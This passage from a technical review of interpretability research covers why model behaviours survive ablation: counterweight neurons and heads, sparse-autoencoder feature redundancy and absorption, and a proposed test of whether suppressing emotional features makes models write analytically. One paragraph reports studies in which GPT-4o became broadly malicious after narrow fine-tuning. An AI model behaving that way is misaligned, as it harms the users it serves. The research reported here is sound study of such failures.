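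The amounts differ widely between models. At full inversion, one Gemma neuron provided 31 percent of the remaining margin on true statements and 22 percent on false ones. The Llama neuron in the table provided 1.7 percent on true statements.

### How well the straight line holds

Of the 81 units within the core's reach, 68 responded reliably, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Of the other 13, seven had slopes near zero and six narrowly missed the statistical threshold. Saying that 68 units "follow the law" slightly overstates the result, because the test covered only the slope. With a single constant for both true and false statements, the line explained less than a tenth of the variance for two of the 68. The fit improves considerably when each kind of statement has its own constant.

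Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and tested them at +½ and −½. Depending on the model, the lines explained between 65 and 91 percent of the variance in the new measurements. Joining the neighbouring measured points gave a misfit about four times smaller. Because the new doses lay between the old ones, this test can establish only that the response is smooth and roughly straight. Beyond full inversion, most of the responses level off and the linear law no longer applies.

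The couplings seem to be built into the trained weights. Without running the model, Ahmad and colleagues computed how closely the direction the core writes matches the directions each unit reads. Units with a closer match tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. However, the match doesn't predict the sign of the slope, and it correlates with a unit's ordinary contribution about as well as with the slope. The same responses appear in the base versions of all four models, so they don't come from chat training.

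### The name task again

Ahmad and colleagues also applied their method to GPT-2 Small. They used two of the name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, as the core and replaced their activations with those from the same sentence with the names exchanged. Ten heads of the known circuit are in later layers, where this replacement can affect them. Seven of the ten followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886, and the next steepest was a backup head's, at −0.127.

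Two of the remaining heads were backups that did not measurably respond. The third was the other negative name mover, 11.10, whose response was curved. It received most of the core's signal through head 10.7, and when Ahmad and colleagues added 10.7 to the core and moved all three together, the curve straightened. The list of seven is somewhat fragile. Without the measurement from the intact model, two of the reachable heads fail the test, and a head that the swap cannot reach passes it.

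Head 10.7 accounts for about 70 percent of the summed slopes of the seven heads, while McDougall and colleagues had attributed only 39 percent of the repair to the two negative heads combined. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since McDougall and colleagues ablated three name movers and counted only direct contributions, but in both analyses the backup heads account for a share.

### Two estimates for LayerNorm

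The new result on rescaling seems to contradict the old one. Rushing and Nanda estimated the effect of rescaling at around 30 percent of a head's contribution. Ahmad and colleagues examined one counterweight in each of Llama, Gemma and Qwen and found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the change in its contribution. They add that rescaling multiplies a contribution by a positive number, so it could never turn an opposing contribution into a supporting one.

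The interventions were different. Replacing a neuron's activation with the one for the opposite verdict does not necessarily shorten the residual stream vector, and at higher doses it often lengthens it. Ahmad and colleagues say their estimate does not apply to deletion, where rescaling does occur and needs a separate control.

The two estimates also describe different things, because rescaling can be negligible for each unit and still be an important part of the total repair. Suppose rescaling amplifies everything by 2 percent. A neuron that contributes −0.5 then contributes −0.51, but a whole logit of 10 rises by 0.2, which is a good part of what a typical head contributes. The older estimate is rough, but it is more relevant to zero ablation of a feature, which also deletes something.

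### Reserve or release

Ahmad and colleagues argue that an ablation merely releases an opposition that was already present, whereas names like "backup" and "Hydra" suggest that it switches on a reserve. In McGrath and colleagues' toy version of such a reserve, a later component adds nothing while the earlier one has its normal value and supplies the whole missing amount as soon as that value changes. On the dose scale, such a component's contribution would jump just below λ = 1 and then stay flat, but Ahmad and colleagues found smooth slopes.

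This explanation is convincing for head 10.7 and the erasure neurons, because they oppose the answer in the intact model and three research groups have independently measured that opposition weakening. It fits the backup heads less well. The attention direction in the last row of the table counts as a counterweight because its slope is negative, yet it supports the verdict at every dose and supports it more when the core is weak. Several of the backup heads in GPT-2 Small also have negative slopes, although McDougall and colleagues saw no large opposition from them before the ablation. Ablation lifts a restraint on such a unit's support, and that held-back support could just as well be called a reserve.

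An experiment by Rushing and Nanda supports the same conclusion. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to move names. The backup heads also move names on some ordinary text. The intact model therefore already has this ability, and something that the layers in between write into the stream suppresses it during the name task. Much of the dispute is about whether to call this a reserve or an opposition. The factual part is whether the response is sudden or gradual, and the evidence favours a gradual response.

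That evidence has gaps, which Ahmad and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They chose their units because the weights link them to words like "true", "false" and "wrong", so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays may not hold for the whole model, and a real switch could easily be among the units they didn't test. They also verify the law only between the two natural values of the core. Within that range, a neuron's activity stops distinguishing true from false, but the neuron rarely stops firing, so a component that responds only when the neuron is completely inactive might never have reacted. Ahmad and colleagues say they would be refuted by a unit that has almost no coupling to the core in the intact model but becomes active after an ablation, and they accept that their data do not rule this out. They also leave open whether the law extends from a one-token verdict to longer, generated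 answers.

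## Why a behaviour can survive the loss of its features

Unlike attention heads and neurons, which are parts of the model, sparse autoencoder features belong to a description that researchers fit to the model afterwards. This is another reason a behaviour may survive an ablation. Setting a head's output to zero removes everything the head wrote, but ablating a feature, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, can leave some of the same signal in other features and in the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The behaviour can then continue without any self-repair.

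### Influence and necessity

A set of features influences a behaviour if ablating the set changes the behaviour. The set is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, which is a much stronger claim. In the earlier toy case, removing route A lowered the score from 4 to 1 but the behaviour still appeared, so A had a large influence without being necessary.

A set of features can also be necessary for a behaviour even when no single feature in it is. Suppose three features each add 2 to a total, something else subtracts 3, and the behaviour appears when the total is positive. With all three features, the total is 3. Removing one feature lowers it to 1 and the behaviour survives, but removing two lowers it to −1 and the behaviour fails.

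Ablating enough features will break almost any behaviour, so showing that particular features are necessary requires a matched random control. But ablating more features does not always do more damage. In the experiment on true and false statements by Tiwari and colleagues, the number of changed answers peaked at about 96 ablated features and then fell, because the lowest-ranked features had been pushing the answer in the opposite direction.

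### Fifteen features for names

Name completion is one behaviour that can survive the loss of its features. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a small dictionary of 1,024 features on GPT-2 Small's residual stream at layer 9, using only the last token of each prompt. The prompts used 16 names, and each name had at least one feature that was strongly active when that name was the right answer and weakly active when it was the wrong one. Ablating one of these features lowered the right name's lead over the wrong name by an average of 0.67 logits in prompts where the feature's name was the answer, and had little effect on other prompts.

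Munigety then ablated several of these features together:

| Features ablated | Average lead of the right name (logits) | Prompts answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Munigety concludes that the model has redundant pathways for the task. That is probably right, but the table is weaker evidence for it than it first appears, because the fifteen ablated features serve different names and are not fifteen routes to the same answer. A prompt whose answer is "Mary" loses Mary's feature along with others that barely affect it. This is why ablating all fifteen causes an average drop of only 0.38 logits, less than ablating one feature causes on its own prompts.

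Still, most of the lead must come from somewhere else. The fifteen features account for only 31 percent of the variance in the activity at that point, while the whole dictionary accounts for 99.7 percent. Other features may well carry information about the name too. The name also remains at its original place in the sentence, where heads in later layers can copy it, and the counterweight head 10.7 may suppress the answer less. Munigety did not measure the later heads after ablating the features, so the experiment can't distinguish redundancy from self-repair.

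Of the ten features that Munigety examined closely, the two most selective, those for "Sid" and "Eve", had the smallest effects when ablated, though ten features are too few to establish a general rule. Rewording the prompts made a clearer difference. The features stayed almost as active as before, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 logits, on that set of measurements, to 0.42. A feature can therefore keep detecting a name while the model's answer depends on it much less.

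### Nine features that a task needs

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) report results close to the opposite extreme in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. They tested Gemma-2-2B on a task called Word Content, in which the prompt gives arbitrary labels to groups of words. For example, "produce" and "smell" together might be labelled "find". The model then reads a string of words containing one of these groups among distractors, and has to give the group's label.

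Hoang and colleagues looked for features that were active at the last token on at least 90 percent of examples, regardless of the words and labels involved. They found nine in a TopK dictionary at layer 12. They kept only prompts that the intact model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100 percent. Ablating all nine features at the last token, with the remainder added back, reduced it to 18.4 percent. Ablating nine random features that were active about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6 percent, averaged across twenty such sets.

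They repeated the experiment on three other tasks and with two other kinds of dictionary: the early ReLU design, and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. The table gives the accuracy that remained, with the number of ablated features in brackets:

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 95.7% (5) | 65.1% (5) | 64.3% (4) |
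| Word Content | 76.5% (25) | 18.4% (9) | 19.9% (14) |
| Applying a rule about made-up words | 71.3% (78) | 47.1% (22) | 17.9% (20) |
| Translating a word | 89.9% (27) | 72.9% (14) | 66.0% (16) |

The random sets left 92 to 99 percent in every case. The nine features are therefore jointly necessary for most Word Content prompts, although Hoang and colleagues caution that each feature may not be necessary on its own. The overlap they report between the TopK sets implies that four of the nine are also among the five features for repeated sequences, so these four are not specific to Word Content.

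A large drop in performance after ablation can make a feature seem to carry more information than it did. If one feature writes +10 along some direction and another writes −9, later layers receive 1. Ablating the positive feature leaves −9, which may do far more damage than losing a signal of 1. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found signs of this disrupted cancellation in GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen models. Removing only what each feature writes outside the direction along which the model's activity varies most reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the average damage, which fits disrupted cancellation better than the loss of that direction. The random sets in the Word Content experiment matched the nine features in activity, but not necessarily in how much they cancel against other features, so disrupted cancellation could explain part of the fall to 18.4 percent.

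### Why the two results differ

The experiments used different models, tasks and dictionaries, so the reason for the contrast is uncertain. The most plausible explanation is how the researchers chose features. Munigety looked for features tied to one answer, and on each prompt the intervention suppressed roughly one feature that mattered. Hoang and colleagues looked for features that were active whatever the answer was, and on each prompt their intervention suppressed nearly all nine.

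Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a similar contrast within a single model and task. They gave Gemma-2-2B the name task and, for each prompt, ranked the features at all 26 layers by their estimated effect on the right answer. Ablating the 256 features that ranked in the top tenth on at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100 percent. Ablating each prompt's own top tenth lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. However, the second ablation also removed many more features, a thousand or more, and they give no random control for it, so its size may explain part of the damage.

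Shared features may be dispensable here but vital in Word Content because the two studies select features differently. Li and Subramani's method can score a feature only if its activation changes when the two names swap places. A feature that helps the model copy whichever name is right might be equally active in both versions, in which case it would not have been among the 256. Hoang and colleagues' rule favours this kind of feature. The shared features that Li and Subramani found did matter on other tasks. Ablating them removed all of the model's accuracy at addition and 55 to 72 percent of its accuracy on three multiple-choice tasks.

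Tiwari and colleagues measured the effect of selection more directly by comparing equal-sized sets of features. They started from a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's activity whether a statement is true. When they ablated features that the probe relied on but the model's answer did not strongly depend on, 6 percent of the answers changed, compared with 1 percent for random features. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the answer changed at least twice as many.

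The position of the ablation probably explains less. Both the fifteen features and the nine were ablated only at the last token, which left the names and words earlier in the prompt intact. That text helps if later layers can still look up what they need from it. But Hoang and colleagues' account suggests that the nine features help the model do this lookup, in which case the intact text is of little use.

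The type of dictionary matters. On Word Content, the same selection rule found 25 features in the ReLU dictionary and nine in the TopK dictionary. Ablating the 25 ReLU features did much less damage than ablating the nine TopK features. The model and layer were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from how each dictionary divides up the model's activity.

### Splitting, absorption and sharding

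A dictionary may have no single feature for a concept, even if one feature has the right label. Splitting is the simplest case. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines it as several narrow features in a larger dictionary dividing up, with almost no overlap, the texts that activated one broad feature in a smaller dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation marks" feature that splits into separate features for commas, periods and question marks. Ablating the comma feature then doesn't affect how the model handles question marks.

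In absorption, a general feature stays silent on some of the cases it should cover, because a more specific feature has taken them over. Training rewards this. Let w₁ be the model's direction for "starts with S" and w₂ its direction for the word "short", at right angles to each other. On a word such as "sun", the relevant activity is w₁, and on "short" it is w₁ + w₂. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both words perfectly:

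| Dictionary | Active on "sun" | Active on "short" | What remains of "short" after ablating the "starts with S" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature for w₁, one for w₂ | 1 feature | 2 features | w₂ |
| One feature for w₁, one for w₁ + w₂ | 1 feature | 1 feature | w₁ + w₂ |

The dictionary in the bottom row uses fewer active features, so sparsity pressure favours it. Its "starts with S" feature is off on "short", so the model still receives the full w₁ after the ablation. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) analyses this two-direction case but notes that the analysis does not show that the best possible dictionary would absorb features.

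In trained sparse autoencoders, a specific feature can replace a more general one on some tokens. *A is for Absorption* (2024) examined a feature that seemed to represent words starting with S but did not activate on "short". A feature specific to the word "short" activated instead, and ablating it on that token had a far larger effect than ablating any other feature. Someone who ablated only the general S feature would find that the model could still identify the first letter of "short", and might wrongly conclude that the model had compensated for the ablation.

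Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe another pattern, which they call sharding. Several features write nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts. For example, a dictionary might have one feature for colour in one kind of sentence and another for colour in a different kind. Ablating one feature leaves the concept of colour intact in sentences where the other is active.

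Zhang and Wang tested a pair of features from a TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M. One was active around "the" 316 times, and the other around possessives such as "whose" 57 times. They were active together only 7 times. In prompts where both features were off, adding equal amounts of each direction separately raised the logit of the same token by 0.56 and 0.61, and the overall effects on the output were very similar. The two directions are about 42 degrees apart, so "nearly the same direction" is a little generous, but the similar effects are good evidence that the features have similar functions. In a broader sample of pairs with similar directions, 21.5 percent were active at largely separate positions. In another 15.3 percent, one feature was active mostly at positions where the other was also active, which is compatible with absorption.

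In all of these patterns, the ablation misses part of the concept, usually on other tokens or in other contexts, and the model itself does not change. Redundancy on the same token is more likely when several related features are active together, which *A Geometric View* calls a feature family. Ablating one member then leaves the others in place, which is a reason to suppress related features jointly.

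A larger dictionary doesn't solve the problem. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) found that small dictionaries miss information that larger ones capture, while features in larger dictionaries often break down into combinations of features from smaller ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B shared just 30 percent of their features, even though they differed only in the random starting point of their training. But splitting may not explain why features vary from prompt to prompt. When Li and Subramani switched to dictionaries four times as large, the share of features that recurred across prompts stayed the same on two tasks, including the name task, and dropped only slightly on a third.

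### The same concept at several layers

A concept can also have features at many layers. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) matched features in Gemma 2 2B by the similarity of their directions. A feature at the end of a layer can have matching predecessors in the residual stream entering the layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output. Switching the feature off usually required switching off all its predecessors, and new predecessors sometimes appeared after one was removed.

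Other researchers have found features that are silent in the intact model but become active, and affect the output, once earlier features are removed. This recruitment of features can look sudden even when the residual stream changes gradually, because the encoder sets every activation below its threshold to zero.

### Differences between autoencoder families

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied features that respond to one word and its variants, such as "triangle" and "triangles". Such features make it easy to compare families of dictionaries because the word is known. They ran 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model with one family of dictionaries. In 178 of them, ablating a single-word feature lowered the word's logit more than ablating a comparable random feature did.

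How much the word depended on its feature varied widely. Cho and colleagues read the residual stream immediately after the edit, as if that layer were the model's last, and ranked every token by its score. They counted a word as recovered if its rank number had at most doubled (or was still within the top five):

| Model | Family of dictionaries | Words that kept their rank |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 70.6% |
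| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama Scope | 95.5% |

Cho and colleagues conclude that, even in the same model, a token can depend on its feature under one sparse autoencoder family and be locally redundant under another. Their evidence doesn't establish this for Llama Scope, because they tested it only on two Llama-type models, so the model and the family changed together. The comparison on Gemma-3-1B supports the conclusion better, since 91 percent of words kept their rank under Gemma Scope and 68 percent did under BatchTopK. On Gemma-2-2B, the two families hardly differ by this measure.

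"Recovery" is also a slightly misleading name. Cho and colleagues take the reading before any later part of the model has run, so later computation cannot have restored the word. Its signal was already in the residual stream outside the ablated feature, which makes this redundancy rather than self-repair.

The choice between TopK and JumpReLU does not seem to explain the differences. BatchTopK features, which resemble TopK, had larger effects on later layers than Gemma Scope's JumpReLU features for the same tokens. But when Cho and colleagues compared TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries of equal size at one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the JumpReLU features mattered somewhat more. They suspect that other parts of the training, such as the data, explain the differences. Researchers who switch to another family of dictionaries therefore have to repeat their ablations.

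In Gemma-2-2B, ablating these features in the last quarter of the layers reduced the word's logit 13 to 30 times as much as ablating them in the first quarter. Early ablations disrupted the following layers more. An early feature may therefore look unimportant when judged by its effect on the output, even though later layers make considerable use of it.

### Information in the unexplained remainder

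The usual ablation deliberately leaves the unexplained remainder in place, so any part of the concept that the dictionary failed to capture survives. How much of the concept could survive this way depends on the dictionary. Munigety's left less than 1 percent of the variance unexplained, since it covered only one kind of sentence. On Li and Subramani's tasks, the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries left 6 percent unexplained at the first layer and 53 percent at layer 22.

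Li and Subramani also recorded the remainder at every layer of the intact model and kept it fixed during the ablations. Each later layer therefore gets back part of what the intact model computed, possibly including information about the right answer, so the behaviour may survive more easily than it would in an ordinary run.

In *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found that they could often restore a lost behaviour while the targeted features stayed suppressed, mainly through information in the remainder, the part of the model's activations that the autoencoder does not reconstruct. A model does not necessarily use this information on its own. The remainder was still present when Word Content accuracy fell to 18.4 percent and when the correct names in Li and Subramani's experiment lost almost all their probability.

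## Whether models turn to analytical framing

Features for emotion, storytelling and personal voice are obvious targets for suppression. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and smaller open models have sparse autoencoder features for particular emotions. One hypothesis is that a model turns to analysis when such features are suppressed. Asked for a condolence letter to a friend whose father has died, it might explain that grief is a common response to loss and tends to ease with time, whereas the unedited model would have written about the father.

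The hypothesis is that a model with features for emotional, personal or narrative treatment suppressed still answers the request coherently, but relies more on analytical framing (abstract, structured and impersonal explanation) than the unedited model does. Under this hypothesis, suppressing comparable random features does not produce the same shift. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly.

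A contemplative voice like the one Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen observed is not enough to count as analytical framing, because reflective prose can still be personal. A letter that merely becomes short and flat would not count either.

### Four explanations

If the letters did change in this way, at least four different things could have happened inside the model.

The model might have started using an analytical pathway that was inactive or weak while the emotional features were active. Or the emotional features might have been inhibiting a competing analytical style, which grew stronger once they were suppressed. The model might also have fallen back on its default register, with no other style gaining support. Finally, the suppressed features might have done little more than promote emotional words, so suppressing them would change the letter's vocabulary but not its plan.

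| Explanation | Analytical features | The letter | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Idle or weak before, active afterwards | More analytical than the model's neutral prose | Holding these features at their old values leaves the letter just as analytical |
| Release | Rise when the emotional features fall | More analytical than the model's neutral prose | Raising the emotional features in other texts does not lower the analytical ones |
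| Fallback | No increase | Resembles the model's neutral prose | The letter is clearly more analytical than that prose |
| Loss of emotional words | No increase | Makes the same points in the same order, in plainer words | The letter makes different points |

Recruitment and release are hard to tell apart by their results. Suppose the prompt gives the analytical style 3 units of support and the emotional features take away 2, leaving 1. Suppressing those features brings the total back to 3. The total is also 3 if the style starts with 1 unit and a new route adds 2 after the suppression. Researchers could distinguish them by blocking the emotional features' inhibition of the analytical style while leaving the features on. Analytical support should rise to 3 if release is the explanation and stay at 1 if recruitment is.

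Researchers can easily mistake a loss of emotional words for a change of framing, because many automatic measures of style count words. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Presa and de Oliveira, 2026) describes some features in Llama 3.1 8B that directly promote the words for an emotion, and others that promote a setting. For example, one boredom feature promotes "wait" and "patience", and later layers turn the scene into boredom. Presa and de Oliveira amplified these features and did not remove them, but ablating a feature that directly promotes emotional words would probably delete "heartbroken" from a letter and leave the rest of the letter's plan unchanged.

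### A default that is analytical and emotional

A fallback can look like analysis only if the model's default register is already analytical, and there is good evidence that it is, at least in essays. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, 55 of them with access to GPT-4o mini. Essays largely generated with the model contained about half as many pronouns as essays by people without access. They also scored higher for analytical language and relied more on statistics and expert opinion, and less on personal experience.

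Revising essays had a similar effect. The same team gave three newer models 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, along with an expert's comments on each. The models' general revisions cut pronouns by 40 to 60 percent, and the models still cut them by 31 to 56 percent when the prompt asked for minimal edits. When the students revised their own essays, the share of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5 percent.

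The pronoun counts and the analytical scores are not independent findings. LIWC, the word-counting program that calculates the scores, gives a lower analytical score to text with more pronouns, so deleting "I" and "my" automatically raises the score.

The models' revisions also used more emotional language, with 37 to 54 percent more positive words and 24 to 38 percent more negative words. The default register in these essays is therefore impersonal but still uses emotional language, so the fallback explanation predicts letters with few pronouns or anecdotes but a fair number of emotional words. If the suppressed letters contained hardly any emotional words, a fallback alone could not explain them.

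All of this evidence comes from argumentative essays, which already call for analysis. A model's default could be quite different for a letter to a bereaved friend, and researchers would have to measure it separately.

A model may also shift into academic prose when no emotional feature has been suppressed. Presa and de Oliveira found a feature in Llama that makes stories convey emotion through physical detail. Amplifying it moderately added streetlamps and a corner table to a scene of two people breaking up over dinner. At higher strengths, the writing collapsed into academic prose, which they compare to peer review with citations. Academic prose after a suppression could therefore be a sign of disturbance, which is why the comparison with random features matters.

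### Whether styles compete

Release requires styles to compete, and the clearest hint that they do comes from work on a model's helpful persona. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) studies versions of GPT-4o that became broadly malicious after further training on bad advice about one narrow topic. This training had reduced the activation of a feature that is normally strongest at the start of the assistant's turn. Adding the feature's direction back brought the rate of misaligned answers below 1 percent. GPT-5 compared answers steered in the two directions and described those with the feature added as "clear, neutral, practical advice" and those with it subtracted as "creative, abstract, and whimsical".

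Suppressing a plain, practical style therefore produced another coherent style, but the shift was nearly the opposite of the hypothesized one, away from sober explanation. Subtracting the direction can also push past zero, in which case the whimsy may be a response to a reversed signal rather than an existing style that the plain one had masked. OpenAI speculates that training a model to adopt a new persona generally involves suppressing the default one. That claim is about changes to the weights and leaves open whether the two personas suppress each other in a frozen model.

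The same work suggests that the default persona is not purely analytical. The ten features that best restored good behaviour included several for explanation and advice, but also one for grief-filled notices and one for supportive personal anecdotes. Suppressing emotional features could therefore weaken the default persona along with the emotional style.

Presa and de Oliveira found a case in which weakening one style was not enough for another to take over. They identified the feature in Llama most closely associated with the standard assistant voice and subtracted it while asking the model about its inner experience and memories. They tried ten strengths, with three prompts and three random seeds at each. The usual disclaimers about having no feelings persisted until much stronger suppression led to false claims about which company had made the model, and then to endless repetition. Lyrical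 first-person text without a disclaimer appeared only when they also amplified a second feature, and only in 1 of 25 samples. The count was 9 of 25 when it included lyrical passages that followed a disclaimer.

Suppressing a feature can increase reflective language. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that suppressing one feature involved in mathematical reasoning made a model's output longer and raised its "metacognitive density", a measure of language about the reasoning, by 34.17. Suppressing another reasoning feature lowered the same measure by 19.38. Neither was an emotional feature, and because the effects went in opposite directions, they aren't evidence that models become more reflective whenever a feature is suppressed.

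Two experiments deal more directly with emotion, though both used dense directions, which are averages over a model's whole activity, rather than sparse autoencoder features. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, built one direction for sharing a person's feelings and another for conveying an understanding of their experience. Adding the direction for shared feeling to Qwen2.5-7B raised an automatic score for emotional response by 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 2. In Qwen and Llama, it also lowered the score for understanding, as expected if the two compete.

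The reverse experiment is more relevant, and it showed no such sign. When Jisun removed either direction from every layer of Qwen and Llama, judges scored the answers about the same as after removing random directions. But the test used only 15 prompts and could have missed anything smaller than about one point on a seven-point scale. The measure of understanding was also poor, since in Qwen the classifier could not distinguish answers to emotional prompts from answers to neutral ones. Conveying that one understands a person's grief also differs from explaining grief in the abstract, so even a clear rise in measured understanding would have been only indirect support for a turn to analytical framing.

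In the other experiment, Chulo and Joshi (2026, *Decomposing Theory of Mind*) steered Gemma-3-4B towards correct answers about what characters in short stories believe. In one story, a colleague swaps the milk in a barista's jug while the barista is looking away, and the model has to say which milk the barista thinks is in it. They report that accuracy rose from 32.5 to 46.7 percent. They also trained 45 probes for different kinds of thinking and counted the layers, from 10 to 20, in which each probe detected its target. On average, the count for perceiving emotion rose by 1.73 layers, while the counts for questioning and for finding a single best answer each fell by more than one.

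Chulo and Joshi conclude that emotional understanding, rather than analysis, drives success on this task, but their data support a weaker claim. The steered model still scored below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. The researchers trained the probes on short first-person stories written by Gemma, so the probes may partly detect writing style. The reading for generating hypotheses, which sounds fairly analytical, rose almost as much as the one for perceiving emotion. They also didn't compare the steering with a random direction, so it is unclear whether the shift was specific to the steering. At most, the experiment shows that emotional and some analytical readings can move in opposite directions, not that removing emotion would raise the analytical readings.

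### Asking a model to leave something out

Analytical features can also become more active without any suppression. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely it was that two ambiguous events were connected. In three open models, adding a reminder in the prompt to be cautious about unsupported connections increased the activation of features for weighing evidence and considering alternatives, and reduced that of features for details of the scenario.

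This resembles the hypothesized shift from particulars to analysis, but a sentence in the prompt caused it. Part of the increase may reflect the reminder's wording, since text about uncertainty tends to activate features for uncertainty. Mai and colleagues also added the ten largest feature changes directly to the models' activity, without the reminder. The average rating of the connection, on a scale from 1 to 7, fell from 5.94 to 4.48 in Llama and from 5.12 to 4.04 in Gemma, so these features evidently influence the answer. But because the edit combined all ten changes, the result doesn't establish whether suppressing the features for details would be enough to make the models more analytical.

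An instruction to leave something out is closer to suppression. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave six models 100 requests for advice, with and without an instruction to leave moral considerations aside. In one example, the user has missed a deadline and harmed their team, and the instruction is to give a purely practical plan for self-protection. The models then judged one another's answers without knowing which model wrote them. One label covered moral concerns recast as strategy, such as honesty presented as a way to reduce risk.

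One might expect this recasting to be a way around the instruction, but it was more common without it:

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37 | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39 | 10 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 68 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 | 13 |

With the instruction, most answers left out moral concerns. The judges often disagreed about whether an answer had recast a concern or dropped it, so the exact counts are uncertain, but this disagreement is too small to explain most of the differences. Someone who read only the answers written under the instruction might have thought the strategic language was a substitute for moral concerns, but it was already common without the instruction. Researchers could make the same mistake with feature suppression if they don't measure the model's default behavior.

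Under the instruction, DeepSeek-R1's visible reasoning still acknowledged the moral concern in 83 of 100 cases, but set it aside as outside the task. The concern did not come up in the other 17, and none of the 100 contained an objection to leaving it out.

Two studies of forbidden words had similar results. Both are named after a finding in psychology that people who try not to think of a white bear may think of it more. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told models not to mention a concept, such as knives, and used probes to look for it in the models' internal activity. They analysed only answers that avoided the forbidden word. The concept persisted but didn't fully rebound, as the probe readings were far higher than when the prompt didn't involve the concept, though generally lower than when the prompt asked the model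 to include it.

The answers also stayed slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than answers to prompts that never raised it. When the forbidden topic was self-harm, models often wrote about crisis management, safety planning and psychiatric care instead. This is perhaps the closest documented case of models treating a painful subject in a professional, impersonal way, but they had been told to avoid the topic, and they may well write about self-harm this way by default.

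Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found a rebound in most of the nine open models they tested. Their baseline was the probability of X after an instruction like "do not mention X" and the longest filler text. After other filler, X became more probable than in this baseline, especially if the filler was about a related subject. A word is often more likely to appear again soon after it is used, so some of this rebound may come from the mention of X rather than the prohibition.

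### Why an instruction differs from an edit

An instruction to leave out a concept adds words to the context that attention heads can attend to at every later step, so the model has access to both the concept and the user's request to omit it. Chat models have also been trained on many requests of this kind, so leaving feelings out of a letter on request is an ordinary writing task.

Unlike a written instruction to avoid a topic, a feature edit adds no words to the prompt, so the only trace of it in the model's context is the altered text the model has already written. Head 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, for example, suppresses only words that have already occurred in the text. The instruction "Do not mention knives" gives such a head a word to attend to, but ablating a feature for knives does not.

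Telling a model to avoid a concept makes that concept easier to detect inside the model than if it had never been mentioned, whereas successfully ablating the concept's features should make it harder to detect. So if a model writes analytically because a user asked it to leave feelings out, that is weak evidence about what it would do without its emotional features.

### A test with letters of condolence

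Letters of condolence would suit a direct test, because good ones are emotional and personal and usually include a small story. Researchers could write 200 requests, each giving the name of the person who died, their relationship to the letter's recipient and one shared memory. The model would answer every request in three conditions: unsteered, with emotional, personal and narrative features suppressed, and with random features suppressed. The random features should match the targeted ones in number, in how often and how strongly they activate, and in the size of the resulting edit.

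Suppressing a single "grief" feature would probably achieve little. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) found that a passage about grief activates features for loss, absence, loneliness, memory and love, among others. At one layer, 310 of 16,384 features were active on emotional text but not on neutral text. Selecting features by their effect gives shorter lists. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) identified an average of 3.3 features per layer for each emotion that together substantially affected the models' inferences about what someone felt. Features that help a model recognise sadness may not be the ones it uses to write a sad letter, so the researchers should check their selection on a separate set of letters.

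Researchers should choose the emotional features by comparing emotional texts with a broad mixture of other writing. If they used only analytical essays as the contrast, they would find features that separate emotion from analysis. Subtracting a direction built from that contrast would push the model directly toward analysis, producing the predicted result whether or not the model compensated. Zero ablation is similarly safer than negative steering because it does not push an active feature past zero.

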